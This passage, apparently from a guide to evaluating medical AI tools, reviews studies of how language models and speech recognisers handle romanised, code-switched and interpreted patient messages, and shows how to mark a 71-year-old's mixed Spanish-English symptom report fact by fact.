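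Weighted F1 falls in every row, but the size of the drop is only loosely related to the change in emergency recall. In Kannada, Qwen lost 22 points of F1 but less than 4 points of recall. In Hindi, it lost only 4 points of F1 but almost 14 points of recall, which is far more dangerous because it means more missed emergencies. Both models caught more emergencies in romanised Marathi than in Marathi script.

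Most of the F1 gap came from non-emergency questions. Across four of the strongest models, the share of these labelled "insufficient information" rose from 12.8% in the usual script to 25.2% in Latin letters. The share of emergencies that the models caught hardly changed (66.8% and 65.4%), and they labelled fewer emergencies as non-emergencies in Latin letters (15.3%, against 21.2% in the usual script). The models missed about a third of emergencies in either script, which is a more serious problem than the gap between the scripts.

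The harm from an "insufficient information" result depends on what the product does next. If it asks the patient a question, she loses a minute, but if it puts her message in a queue, an emergency could wait for hours.

The people who wrote in Latin letters may also have asked different questions from those who used the usual script. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had graded for urgency. GPT-4o translated each prompt into both scripts of all six languages. Weighted F1, averaged over five models, was still 5.4 points lower for Latin letters, so the script lowers performance even when the content is the same.

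Uncertainty in the labels limits the precision of these results. People labelled all the WhatsApp messages, using rules the researchers wrote with specialists in maternal and newborn care. In a check on 200 messages, independent annotators agreed on 87.5%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.74 overall but about 0.5 for Marathi script and romanised Telugu, which had only 17 messages each.

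Annotator agreement was almost the same for the two scripts overall, so poor labels probably don't explain the gap. But poor labels could easily distort the result for one language, and they may partly explain GPT-4o's very low recall in Marathi script. Annotators also had to choose "emergency" over "insufficient information" when in doubt, so some of the missed emergencies may be messages that a doctor wouldn't consider urgent.

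Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at this charity. They multiply the 41 million people it has reached since 2014 by the romanised share of messages (56%) and an average performance loss of 8.6%. The estimate illustrates scale rather than forecasting errors, because it assumes that each person sends one message for a model to triage and treats the performance loss as a rate of extra errors.

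### Understanding the message and still getting it wrong

In one example from *Script Gap*, a woman asks in romanised Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described the message as a general inquiry with no symptoms, which should have made it a non-emergency, but labelled it "insufficient information". It correctly labelled similar questions in English and in Marathi script.

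To find out how common this was, the researchers had Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, write out its reasoning as it sorted romanised messages. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reasoning captured what the patient meant, regardless of the final label. The table shows the share of wrongly labelled messages that Qwen3-32B had also misunderstood.

| | Translated HealthBench prompts | Real WhatsApp messages |
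|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 8% | 27% |
| Punjabi | 18% | 53% |
| Marathi | 34% | 61% |
| Nepali | 39% | 66% |
| Telugu | 69% | 74% |
| Kannada | 70% | 81% |

The model had understood nearly three-quarters of the real Hindi messages it mislabelled. In the other five languages, most errors occurred because the model misunderstood the message. The finding that models understand romanised messages but fail to act on them therefore fits Hindi much better than Kannada. A developer could try to fix the Hindi errors by changing how the tool decides urgency, but that won't help when the tool has misunderstood the message.

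The researchers repeated the comparison using only translated prompts that the tested model had understood in both scripts. Weighted F1 was still 3.8 points lower for Latin letters, with a loss of 11 points in Kannada and a small gain in Punjabi. GPT-5.1 judged whether the tested model had understood each prompt, and in a small check it agreed with a person about 86% of the time. Its instructions also let it accept reasoning that missed minor details, so the tested model may have missed something relevant to urgency in a few of the messages counted as understood.

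As with the ChatGPT Health case of early respiratory failure, testers have to check both the summary and the urgency label.

### Where the test messages come from

The table above also shows a weakness of translated test cases. In every language, misunderstanding made up a larger share of the errors on real messages than on translated ones. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, since one set is about pregnancy and newborn babies and the other covers health in general. But translators, unlike patients, start from a clear English sentence, settle anything ambiguous, and spell each word the same way throughout.

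Real messages from the clinic are the best source of test messages, as long as testers have patients' consent or legal permission to use them and someone removes identifying details. They include spellings that test writers are unlikely to invent. In one set of Indian health questions, a woman typed "det" for "date" and "piryat" for "period". But real messages contain few rare emergencies, and they leave out people who gave up on the tool because it didn't understand them.

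Native speakers can fill those gaps by writing new messages. Explaining the case aloud in their own language, or showing them pictures, is better than giving them an English text, because they will tend to follow the text's wording and order. They should type on their own phones with their usual keyboard settings.

Human translation keeps the facts of each case the same, which makes languages easy to compare, but the translated messages are usually tidier than those patients write. Machine translation is cheaper, but if the model under test or a closely related one translates the cases, they will probably be too easy for the tested model because the phrasing is like its own.

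Machines are especially unreliable at producing mixed-language text. Gupta and colleagues report that language models tend to drift back into English or switch languages at points where no bilingual speaker would. Giving the model a definition of code-switching, or rules about where a switch may occur, works better than telling it to act like a bilingual person. Even then, bilingual speakers need to read the results and discard any that sound unnatural.

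In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) started with professionally translated health information pages available in 15 languages and had GPT-4o write 28,800 questions from them. The questions cover 18 tasks, such as resisting a false suggestion, admitting uncertainty and protecting private details. Two doctors rated the questions, and native speakers checked a sample in each language.

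On average, the 13 models did best in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Spanish, and worst in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. The drop varied widely by model. When asked to abstain if unsure, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Phi-4-mini both scored about 91% in the middle group of languages (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali). In the lowest group, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% and Phi-4-mini 24.5%.

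CLINIC is useful for ruling out a model that can't handle a language at all, but less useful for approving an intake tool. Its tasks don't include summarising a patient's own message. Its main robustness score averages results on questions altered with code-switching, misspellings, abbreviations, distractions or all four combined. The score compares a model's answer to the altered question with its answer to the original, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to both also scores well.

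### A study that found little difference between languages

More encouragingly, Chimirri and colleagues' study of 4,917 rare-disease cases found that language models made the right diagnosis about equally often in all ten languages tested.

How they made their prompts probably explains much of the contrast with *Script Gap*. They started from a coded list of each patient's findings and used existing translations of a standard medical vocabulary, with a sentence template for each language, so the models received correctly spelled medical terms. For the 71-year-old, a Spanish prompt of this kind would contain something like "claudicación mandibular", the textbook term for her jaw pain, whereas she writes "me duele la mandíbula al masticar".

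This method tests whether a model can use its medical knowledge in another language, and the results suggest it can. It doesn't test whether the model can find the symptom in what a patient typed. The choice of language may also matter, since CLINIC found lower scores in languages with little available text, even though professionals had translated the source material. A developer could cite Chimirri and colleagues as evidence that a model can use medical knowledge in Spanish, but not that an intake tool can read Spanish-speaking patients' messages.

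### Summarising a mixed-language conversation

*CS-Sum* (Suresh, Surana and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models summarise conversations that mix languages. The conversations are everyday chats with no medical content. Native speakers, all university students, rewrote more than 3,000 English dialogues in a mixture of English with Mandarin, Tamil or Malay. Ten models then summarised them in English.

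The researchers identified three common errors and counted how often nine small open models made them. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of summaries with each error across the models and language pairs.

| Error | How it could affect the 71-year-old | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Code-switching loss: the summary relies on the English parts and drops information from the rest | It keeps "I think it's my teeth" but not the jaw pain, which she described in Spanish | 48% to 95% |
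| Meaning shift: the model mistranslates a phrase | Her lost vision becomes a fainting spell | 11% to 89% |
| Speaker misattribution: the summary credits one person's words to another | Her daughter's stress headaches become hers | 4% to 76% |

In one Malay-English chat, Pam tells Lauren that her manager is back tomorrow, then says in Malay that she herself will call in the morning. According to Qwen2.5-7B's summary, the manager will contact Lauren.

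These rates are far too high to apply to current commercial tools, because the nine models are much smaller and GPT-4o marked the summaries under instructions to count any important content missing from the non-English parts. All summaries leave things out, so without the same count for the original English dialogues, the rates can't show how much of the loss comes from mixing languages. The three categories are still useful for marking because each indicates a different fault in the tool.

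Suresh and colleagues also trained the models on 19,014 mixed-language dialogues written by Gemini. The Mandarin-English dialogues switched languages in a noticeably different pattern from those written by people. After this training, the model that had made the fewest errors on Mandarin-English chats made far more, with its rate of code-switching loss rising from 54% to 84% and its rate of meaning shifts from 11% to 77%. Some other models improved. Because the effect of artificial training data varies, developers should check it on messages that people wrote.

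Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* that larger models also have trouble with mixed language. They used 4,161 questions in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, from a pilot chatbot used by 488 women in Mumbai's informal settlements. About 62% of the questions were romanised Hindi, often with borrowed English words such as "pregnancy", and 38% mixed the two languages more fully within a sentence. The researchers tested how well 15 models assigned each question to one of 8 topics and one of 40 subtopics.

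GPT-5 did best, choosing the right topic for 88.6% of questions but both the right topic and subtopic for only 68.3%. Sarvam-M, an open model built for Indian languages, came close with 86.7% and 64.7%. Two other models for Indian languages got both topic and subtopic right less than a quarter of the time, so a developer can't rely on a model just because it was designed for the region.

A wrong subtopic can matter clinically, such as when a question about bleeding in pregnancy goes to general pregnancy advice. But the study had no English version of the questions for comparison, and 40 overlapping subtopics would be hard to choose between in any language. The human annotators worked from a detailed manual, while the models received only the category names. Some of the errors therefore come from the classification scheme rather than the Hinglish. The researchers also removed questions of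 fewer than three words, although a clinic's tool would have to handle them.

### When patients avoid the direct word

One woman in the Mumbai study asked how to get "safaiya" done, meaning an abortion. The word literally refers to cleaning. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the question correctly, but the other four models in that comparison did not. All six misclassified a question about "test tube" treatment, meaning fertility treatment. That question also included the words "family planning", which may have steered the models towards contraception.

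People often speak indirectly about embarrassing or forbidden subjects. In *Between Myths and Metaphors*, Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa (2026) studied how women talk about reproductive health at a charitable hospital in Lahore, Pakistan. They observed 40 consultations, interviewed 22 patients, doctors and nurses, and held five focus groups. From these they wrote 71 prompts in romanised Urdu and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without context. A gynaecologist rated the answers.

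The models struggled with words that have several meanings, words whose meaning has drifted from the dictionary sense, and popular myths about health. The study's 71 prompts from one hospital are enough to identify kinds of failure, but not to estimate how often they would occur elsewhere. The ratings came from a single gynaecologist, so they can't show whether other doctors would have understood the same expressions.

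Humayun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model confused "rokna", which refers to contraception, with "rukna", which refers to miscarriage. A tool that corrects spelling before processing the message could easily change one word into the other.

The researchers had planned to collect these expressions by interviewing patients, but pilot interviews produced few of them, so they moved towards watching real consultations and talking at length with clinicians. A tester who asks volunteers for a list of euphemisms may get few too. Nurses, receptionists and community health workers hear the expressions every day and can say which ones new staff misunderstand.

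Some indirect expressions have no single correct reading. If a patient writes that darkness came before her eyes, the tool should keep her words and ask whether she felt faint or lost her sight. Testers should fail a summary that states either meaning as fact.

### Translating first or reading the original

A product can translate every message into English and then summarise it, or give the original straight to the model. Translating first lets the developer reuse the English instructions and safety checks they have already tested, and a clinician can read the translation. But the translator has to choose one meaning for every ambiguous phrase, and passes only that meaning to the later steps.

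A model that reads the original avoids that forced choice, but it may give more weight to the English parts, label the same facts differently depending on the script, or answer in the wrong language. In CS-Sum, some models wrote their summaries partly or entirely in Chinese after being told to use English.

No single design has done best in every experiment. In CS-Sum, having the same model translate a conversation before summarising it mostly made little difference or lowered the scores. But two models improved clearly on Mandarin-English chats, possibly because an English translation stopped them from replying in Chinese.

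Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert messages before two models triaged them. The table gives weighted F1 in per cent.

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Usual script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Romanised, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, converted to the usual script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

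Translation improved results for romanised messages and made them slightly worse for the rest. Converting romanised text to its usual script worked best, perhaps because it standardises the spelling without changing the words. Gupta and colleagues recommend the reverse, converting other scripts to Latin letters, because models are trained on so much text in that alphabet. The research they cite used consistent romanisation for tasks such as labelling words, whereas patients' spelling varies. Developers should test both methods on real messages.

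A higher F1 can still come with more missed emergencies. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to convert every message to its usual script and reason step by step before choosing a label. They compared this with a selective method, in which the model labels the original message first and goes through the conversion and reasoning only if its answer was "insufficient information". These are the results for romanised messages, in per cent:

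| | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergency recall | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the original | 75.9 | 64.3 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Convert every message | 77.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Convert only unclear messages | 82.5 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 71.5 |

When all messages were converted, GPT-4o's F1 rose by almost 2 points, but its emergency recall fell by more than 12 points. The experiment changed both conversion and step-by-step reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. In an earlier trial on 500 messages, adding reasoning alone barely affected GPT-4o's recall (60%, against 61% without it), so conversion is the more likely cause of the drop.

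The selective method had better recall with both models and needed a second pass for only 24% of messages with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen. But it never rechecks an emergency that the model has labelled "non-emergency", and even with this method the models missed around 30% of romanised emergencies. Testers should therefore examine those cases separately. Newer models are also now available, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with the model used in their product.

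Whichever design a clinic chooses, showing the original message next to the summary helps only if someone on duty reads the language. With spoken messages, the software also has to recognise both languages.

### Marking the mixed Spanish-English message

The 71-year-old's own message mixes Spanish and English throughout, and she mentions her jaw and her eye only in Spanish. A tool that followed only the English parts would read roughly this: "I've had this new headache ... when I brush my hair ... I have to stop and rest ... I think it's my teeth ... but it came back."

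Suppose the tool produces this summary:

> Aged 71. New headache when brushing hair. Has to stop and rest. Thinks it is her teeth. Felt faint yesterday for about five minutes; has recovered. Suggested urgency: routine.

Before the test, bilingual clinicians list the facts that the summary should contain and agree how to read any ambiguous phrase. In this case, they decide that "se me fue la vista del ojo derecho" means lost vision rather than fainting, because fainting would not affect only one eye. They then mark the summary fact by fact.

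| Fact | Language in her message | In the summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 71 | Spanish | Aged 71 | Correct |
| New headache | English | New headache | Correct |
| For two weeks | Spanish | Nothing | Omission |
| At the right temple | Spanish | Nothing | Omission |
| Scalp sore when brushing hair | Both | Headache when brushing hair | Wrong: lost the scalp |
| Jaw pain on chewing | Spanish | Nothing | Omission of a red flag |
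| Jaw pain eases with rest | Both | Has to stop and rest | Wrong: sounds like tiredness |
| Thinks it is her teeth | English | Thinks it is her teeth | Correct |
| Lost sight in right eye yesterday | Spanish | Felt faint yesterday | Mistranslation of a red flag |
| Lasted five minutes, then came back | Both | Five minutes; has recovered | Correct, but about the wrong symptom |

The summary gets four of the ten facts right, but neither of the two red flags. It keeps both facts she gave only in English and one of the five she gave only in Spanish. This suggests code-switching loss, but one message can't prove it, because the tool might have dropped the jaw pain from an all-English message too.

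Testers can find out by running the English version and then one with the languages swapped, in which she writes "my jaw hurts when I chew, tengo que parar y descansar" and "yesterday I lost the sight in my right eye, como cinco minutos". If the tool then reports both red flags but loses the less important facts, which are now in Spanish, the language of each phrase determines what the doctor gets to read. If it still leaves out the jaw pain, the developer has a different fault to fix, one that also puts English-speaking patients at risk.

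## Testing with speech, accents and interpreters

When the 71-year-old speaks her message instead of typing it, software first has to turn the sound into text, and it can fail in ways that tests with typed messages don't catch.

Suppose a patient comes to the clinic with her daughter, and a microphone on the desk records the conversation. The software may mishear words, mix up the speakers, or miss what one woman says when both talk at once. If the patient switches from English to Spanish mid-sentence, the software may transcribe the Spanish as similar-sounding English words or leave it out. If an interpreter is also present, the recording contains most facts twice, once in each language, and the two versions may not agree.

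### Why a low error rate can mislead

Developers usually report a speech recogniser's word error rate, which compares its transcript with a correct one made by a person:

> Word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose the patient says, "Yesterday I couldn't see out of my right eye for about five minutes, but my sight came back." That is 18 words. Here are two faulty transcripts:

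| Transcript | Wrong words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday I **could** see out of my right eye for about five minutes, but my sight came back | 1 | 5.6% |
| Yesterday I couldn't see out my right eye for **around** five minutes, but sight came back | 3 | 16.7% |

The second transcript has three times the error rate of the first but keeps every fact, while the first is missing the one word that should get her seen today. In a 1,000-word conversation, that mistake would add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

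*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate tracks clinical harm, using 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech from mock GP consultations and real follow-up calls after cataract surgery. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct wording and judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and the other automatic scores differed only slightly between harmless and serious errors.

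The researchers left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included some badly garbled ones, so their sample can't show how often dangerous errors occur. Leaving out the perfect transcripts may also have made the scores look less useful than they are. The clinicians disagreed on about a fifth of the cases, mostly over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. Testers can still use the question the clinicians answered, because it is about what a reader would believe rather than how many words are wrong.

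### Scoring the words that matter

One remedy is to score medical terms separately. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) counts errors on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A fixed list avoids a problem with most earlier methods, which use separate software to pick out the medical terms, so a score can change when that software does.

Such a list of medical terms is good for catching one drug swapped for another, but less suited to the way patients talk. It is unlikely to include "couldn't see", "right" and "five minutes", the words that make the 71-year-old's eye symptom alarming.

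Testers can instead list a few key phrases for each case and measure the share that appears in the transcript. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) takes this approach with a tool for breast cancer meetings. Its lists include phrases such as "HER2 negative", and a phrase counts as present if the transcript has wording at least 80% similar to it. This threshold allows for small spelling differences, but it can also miss a reversed meaning, since "could see" and "couldn't see" are about 86% similar by the matching software's usual formula. Negations, numbers and left or right therefore need an exact check.

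Checking against a list of expected phrases also won't detect text the software invents. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) calls for a "harmful hallucination rate", which would separately count invented text that could hurt someone.

### Noise, accents and mixed-up speakers

Clinics are noisy, and even a small increase in transcription errors can make the resulting notes much less safe. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated English consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same software. Mild, steady noise, such as office or traffic sounds, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes that GPT-5.2 rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%.

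Background speech was far worse, raising the unsafe share to 66.9% even at the lowest volume tested. In one noisy transcript, a patient with a sore ankle appeared to say "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. In another, two hours of intense pain became two days, which sounds much less urgent.

A language model rated the notes, and a single major error was enough for a note to be rated unsafe, so these percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic. The comparison between clean and noisy recordings is more reliable because the conversations and the rating method were the same. With steady noise, the urgency label stayed the same in more than 90% of consultations, so checking only the label would have missed most of the damage to the notes.

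Accents are harder to study in isolation. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) includes recordings of 20 simulated medical conversations in African-accented English. Whisper-large-v3, a widely used speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 23.8% on them, compared with 16.0% on a standard collection of recorded meetings. Medical vocabulary could explain some of that gap. To measure the effect of accent alone, testers need people with different accents to speak the same lines into the same microphone.

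The researchers also tested three programs that work out who is speaking. On the nine medical recordings with reliable timings, the programs had error rates of 31% to 58% of speaking time. Seven of nine language models wrote lower-scoring summaries of the conversations from Whisper's transcripts than from transcripts made by people. These systems are now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a current product.

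### Switching language in mid-sentence

An overall error rate can also hide poor performance in a second language. The 71-year-old might say, "Me duele la mandíbula al masticar, I have to stop and rest y se me quita, I think it's my teeth." Ten of the 21 words are Spanish. If the software gets six of those wrong and all the English right, its error rate is 29% overall but 60% on the Spanish. Testers should report the rate for each language separately.

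In *ViMedCSS*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech recognition systems on Vietnamese speech that contains English and other foreign medical terms. Their collection has 34 hours of audio. The table gives word error rates for three of the systems, and for one of those three after further training on this kind of speech.

| System | All words | Switched terms |
|---|---|---|
| VietASR | 27.6% | 58.4% |
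| Whisper-large-v3 | 34.5% | 46.7% |
| PhoWhisper-small | 36.3% | 62.6% |
| PhoWhisper-small, after further training | 23.7% | 19.5% |
| The same, on rare terms left out of its training | 33.7% | 57.3% |

A developer who used the overall rate to choose among systems without further training would pick VietASR, which got more than half the switched terms wrong. Further training helped a lot with terms included in that training, but much less with rare ones. A test that reuses the training vocabulary would therefore overstate how well the product recognises the names of uncommon drugs and diseases.

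The audio came from medical videos on YouTube, so the speakers were mostly explaining medicine, not describing their own symptoms. The switched words were technical terms within ordinary Vietnamese. The 71-year-old switches into everyday Spanish to describe symptoms, which a test built around technical terms wouldn't cover.

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *DASHA*, used real consultations in Hindi and English from rural India. Error rates on the English words were only about 2.5 to 3 points higher than on all words. The gap may be smaller than in Vietnamese because some of these words, such as "madam", are everyday ones for Hindi speakers. The basic system for separating speakers confused the two people for only 1.6% of the time taken by English words. It typically erred there by detecting a change of speaker when the same person was still talking. In an intake conversation, that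 error could attribute half of a patient's sentence to her daughter.

The researchers also replaced one part of their system at a time and scored the resulting lists of patients' conditions by how closely their wording matched a reference list. Improving speaker separation alone lowered the score from 25.2 to 23.7. It helped only when they also improved the speech recogniser. The differences are small and the score is crude, but these results are a reason to retest the whole product after changing any part of it.

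Skipping the transcript made a larger difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.6 when working directly from the recording and 28.6 when working from the transcript. Transcription seems to have lost a good deal of information. A product that writes notes directly from audio may therefore do better, but it leaves testers without a transcript to inspect.

Word error rate can also make software look worse than it is. Korean has two accepted ways to write many English medical terms, so "brace" may appear in Latin letters or as 브레이스. In *When Multiple Scripts Matter* (2026), Seo, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 28.3% to 15.8% when they accepted both spellings of medical terms, units and numbers. They used computer-generated voices, so neither figure predicts performance with patients. Testers should accept both spellings in any language that has them, or they will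 count correct words as errors.

### When the interpreter makes a mistake

Many patients who don't share a language with their doctor speak through an interpreter, and interpreters make mistakes. An AI scribe could in principle detect these mistakes, because the recording also includes the patient's own words. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether two commercial products detected them.

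The researchers wrote five consultations in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors in them. Ten affected what the patient (or a child's carer) told the doctor in Spanish, and ten affected what the doctor said in English. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted as the patient, doctor and interpreter. The researchers played the recordings to both scribes in August 2025. Vendor A advertised support for Spanish, and vendor B's product used GPT-4o. Two researchers checked each note for the planted errors and agreed on 39 of the 40 results before discussion.

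| Planted errors | Number | Carried into A's notes | Carried into B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| In the patient's speech | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
| In the doctor's speech | 10 | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| Additions | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

When a patient described feeling hot and the interpreter said "sweat", both notes recorded sweating. When a carer said a throat itched and the interpreter said it burned, both notes recorded burning.

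In two cases, Vendor A's notes included a detail from the carer's original Spanish that the interpreter had left out. One carer said that a child wheezed, and the other mentioned a yellow crust on a rash. Vendor B's notes included neither detail.

Some notes recorded denials that patients had not made. One doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that there were no black stools, although the patient had never heard that question. In another scene, a patient said she didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and A's note said she had "no other hearing problems", which contradicted what she had said.

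Rabotin and colleagues counted these three denials as interpreter errors that the scribes had carried over. If they had counted them as errors introduced by the software, A's total of carried-over errors would have fallen from 11 to 9 (45%) and B's from 12 to 11 (55%), although the notes would have been just as wrong. Testers should report unsupported denials separately, so that their number doesn't depend on how they are classified.

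The low figures for the doctor's speech don't rule out harm to patients. In one scene, the doctor prescribed two painkiller tablets every six hours and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so neither repeated the interpreter's error. But the patient would take up to 12 tablets a day instead of eight, and anyone who checked the note would find nothing wrong. To be safe for patient instructions, a tool would have to point out when the doctor's and interpreter's versions differ.

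### How far 20 errors can go

The study shows that these products can carry an interpreter's mistakes into a note, even when their makers claim they support Spanish. The difference between the patient's speech (18 of 20 results) and the doctor's (5 of 20) is also too large to dismiss easily, but its cause is unclear. The software may handle Spanish less well than English, or it may give more weight to some speakers than to others.

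Twenty errors are too few to give a dependable rate. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 77%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers wrote the errors. All 20 also came from just five conversations. A difference of one error is too small to rank the vendors. The study also gives no figure for how often interpreters make such mistakes in practice, which a clinic would need to estimate how many patients are at risk.

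The researchers also did not compare the scribes with a doctor taking notes. A doctor who speaks no Spanish hears only the interpreter's version, and would probably have written down all ten of the interpreter's errors in relaying the patient's speech. By that standard, vendor B's product did no worse than a doctor and vendor A's did slightly better. The false statement about hearing is different because it came from the software, not the interpreter.

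The biggest gap is that the researchers saw only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then used the interpreter's English instead. A developer would need to know which, because the remedies are different.

### Bilingual scribes in real clinics

Studies of real consultations are more realistic than scripted tests, but so far they contain little evidence about mixed language. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Sahl AI in family medicine clinics in Riyadh. Doctors listened to recordings of 55 consultations, 40 mainly in Arabic and 15 mainly in English, and rated the tool's unedited English notes. Accuracy averaged 4.53 out of 5 for the Arabic consultations and 4.77 for the English ones (P = .06).

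These are good scores, and having the raters listen to the full recordings is a strength. But 15 English consultations are too few to establish or rule out a difference between the languages. The researchers sorted each consultation by its main language and didn't measure how much the speakers switched between languages. They also didn't assess whether the errors could harm anyone, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the product.

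Average ratings are a poor way to find a rare, dangerous omission. The rating form gives a note that omits loss of vision as an example of one that isn't thorough. If one note in 40 left out such a symptom and scored 1 instead of 5, the average would fall by only 0.1.

Singapore General Hospital built a scribe that supports English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers sat in on 78 consultations in which doctors used it. Of these, 63 were in English, 14 in Mandarin, one in Malay and none in Tamil or Cantonese.

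With the scribe, doctors spent 15% less time on documentation and more time looking at their patients. The researchers see the mix of consultations as evidence that the tool is useful in multilingual settings, but 15 consultations are weak evidence, and the study didn't check whether the notes were accurate. A clinic with Tamil-speaking patients would learn nothing from the study about how well the scribe handles their speech. When a vendor lists the languages its product supports, buyers should ask how many consultations in each language someone has checked.

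### How to run a speech test

A clinic or developer can combine the control of a scripted study with more realistic sound:

1. **Write the encounters.** Start from cases with an agreed list of facts. For the 71-year-old, testers could write one conversation in English, one in mixed Spanish and English, and one with an interpreter. Each important fact should come up only once in her own speech, so that the software can't recover it from a repetition.
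2. **Plant the errors.** Record a version without mistakes, then versions with one mistake each. In one, the interpreter could turn her lost vision into feeling faint. In another, her daughter could talk over her while she describes her jaw.
3. **Use native speakers.** They should have the accents of the clinic's patients, and some should be her age. Actors can describe most of the case in their own words, but they need to say the planted lines exactly.
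4. **Use the clinic's microphone in the clinic's room.** The printer should be on and people should be talking in the corridor. A second microphone close to each speaker provides a clean recording for comparison.
5. **Keep everything.** That means the recording, a correct transcript made by a bilingual person, the software's transcript with its speaker labels, any translation, and the note before anyone edits it.

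Before the test, clinicians should agree on what the note should record when the patient and interpreter differ. A good note might read: "Patient said in Spanish that she lost the sight in her right eye for five minutes; interpreter said she felt faint. Please confirm with patient." A tool that picks one version without flagging the difference should fail, even if that version is correct.

Suppose the note says only "felt faint". The software's transcript shows where things went wrong:

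| Her words in the software's transcript | Step that failed |
|---|---|
| "Se me fue la vista del ojo derecho", labelled as hers | Summarising: the tool had her words and used the interpreter's |
| The same words, labelled as her daughter's | Speaker attribution, and possibly summarising too |
| "Se me fue la vista", without the eye | Speech recognition: the words that remain could mean fainting |
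| Unrelated English words, or a gap | Speech recognition |

To confirm the cause, testers can correct the transcript by hand and rerun only the summarising step. If the note now includes the lost vision, the error came from the transcript.

When a vendor provides only the finished note, testers can play the same recording again with the interpreter's voice removed. If the lost vision appears in the new note, the software can recognise her Spanish, and the interpreter's version overrode it in the first note. If it still doesn't appear, the software more likely never recognised what she said.

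## How outputs are marked

Testers may have hundreds of summaries to mark after running their cases. The cheapest marking methods are worst at detecting the errors most likely to harm a patient, so whether a tool passes can depend on how testers mark its summaries.

### Why word-overlap scores are not enough

The quickest method is to count shared words. ROUGE, a long-established family of scores, measures how many words or short phrases a summary has in common with a reference summary written by a person. Here is a reference summary, followed by a tool's version that leaves out one word:

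> Woman aged 71 with no history of migraine has had a new headache for two weeks.
>
> Woman aged 71 with history of migraine has had a new headache for two weeks.

All 15 words of the second line appear in the first, which has 16. The second line therefore scores 97% (2 × 15 ÷ 31) on ROUGE-1, which counts the single words two texts share, although it gives the doctor a harmless explanation for a dangerous headache. An accurate summary in different words, "She is 71 and never gets migraines; her headache began a fortnight ago", scores 21%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, warns that such scores reflect similar wording rather than clinical meaning.

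These scores also depend on the reference summary being right. An audit in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 11 and 7 per note. A doctor might reasonably leave out some of the missing facts, but a tool would lose marks for including them.

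### Marking fact by fact

A safer method is for clinicians to list the facts in the patient's own account, as they did for the Spanish-English message. Testers then mark every output for that case against this list, called the reference answer. The clinicians should write it before seeing any outputs, so that a tool's wording doesn't influence them.

They also weight each fact by its clinical importance. Suppose critical facts count for 5 points, supporting facts for 2 and peripheral facts for 1. Here is a new summary of the 71-year-old's message:

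> Aged 71. New headache at right temple for two weeks. Scalp sore when brushing hair. Jaw ache, which she thinks is her teeth. Blurred vision yesterday for about five minutes, now normal. No fever or weight loss.

The marker looks for each fact and records it as kept, changed or missing.

| Fact in her message | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 71 | 2 | Kept |
| New headache | 2 | Kept |
| For two weeks | 2 | Kept |
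| At the right temple | 1 | Kept |
| Scalp sore when brushing hair | 2 | Kept |
| Jaw pain on chewing (red flag) | 5 | Changed: no mention of chewing |
| Jaw pain eases with rest | 2 | Missing |
| Thinks it is her teeth | 1 | Kept |
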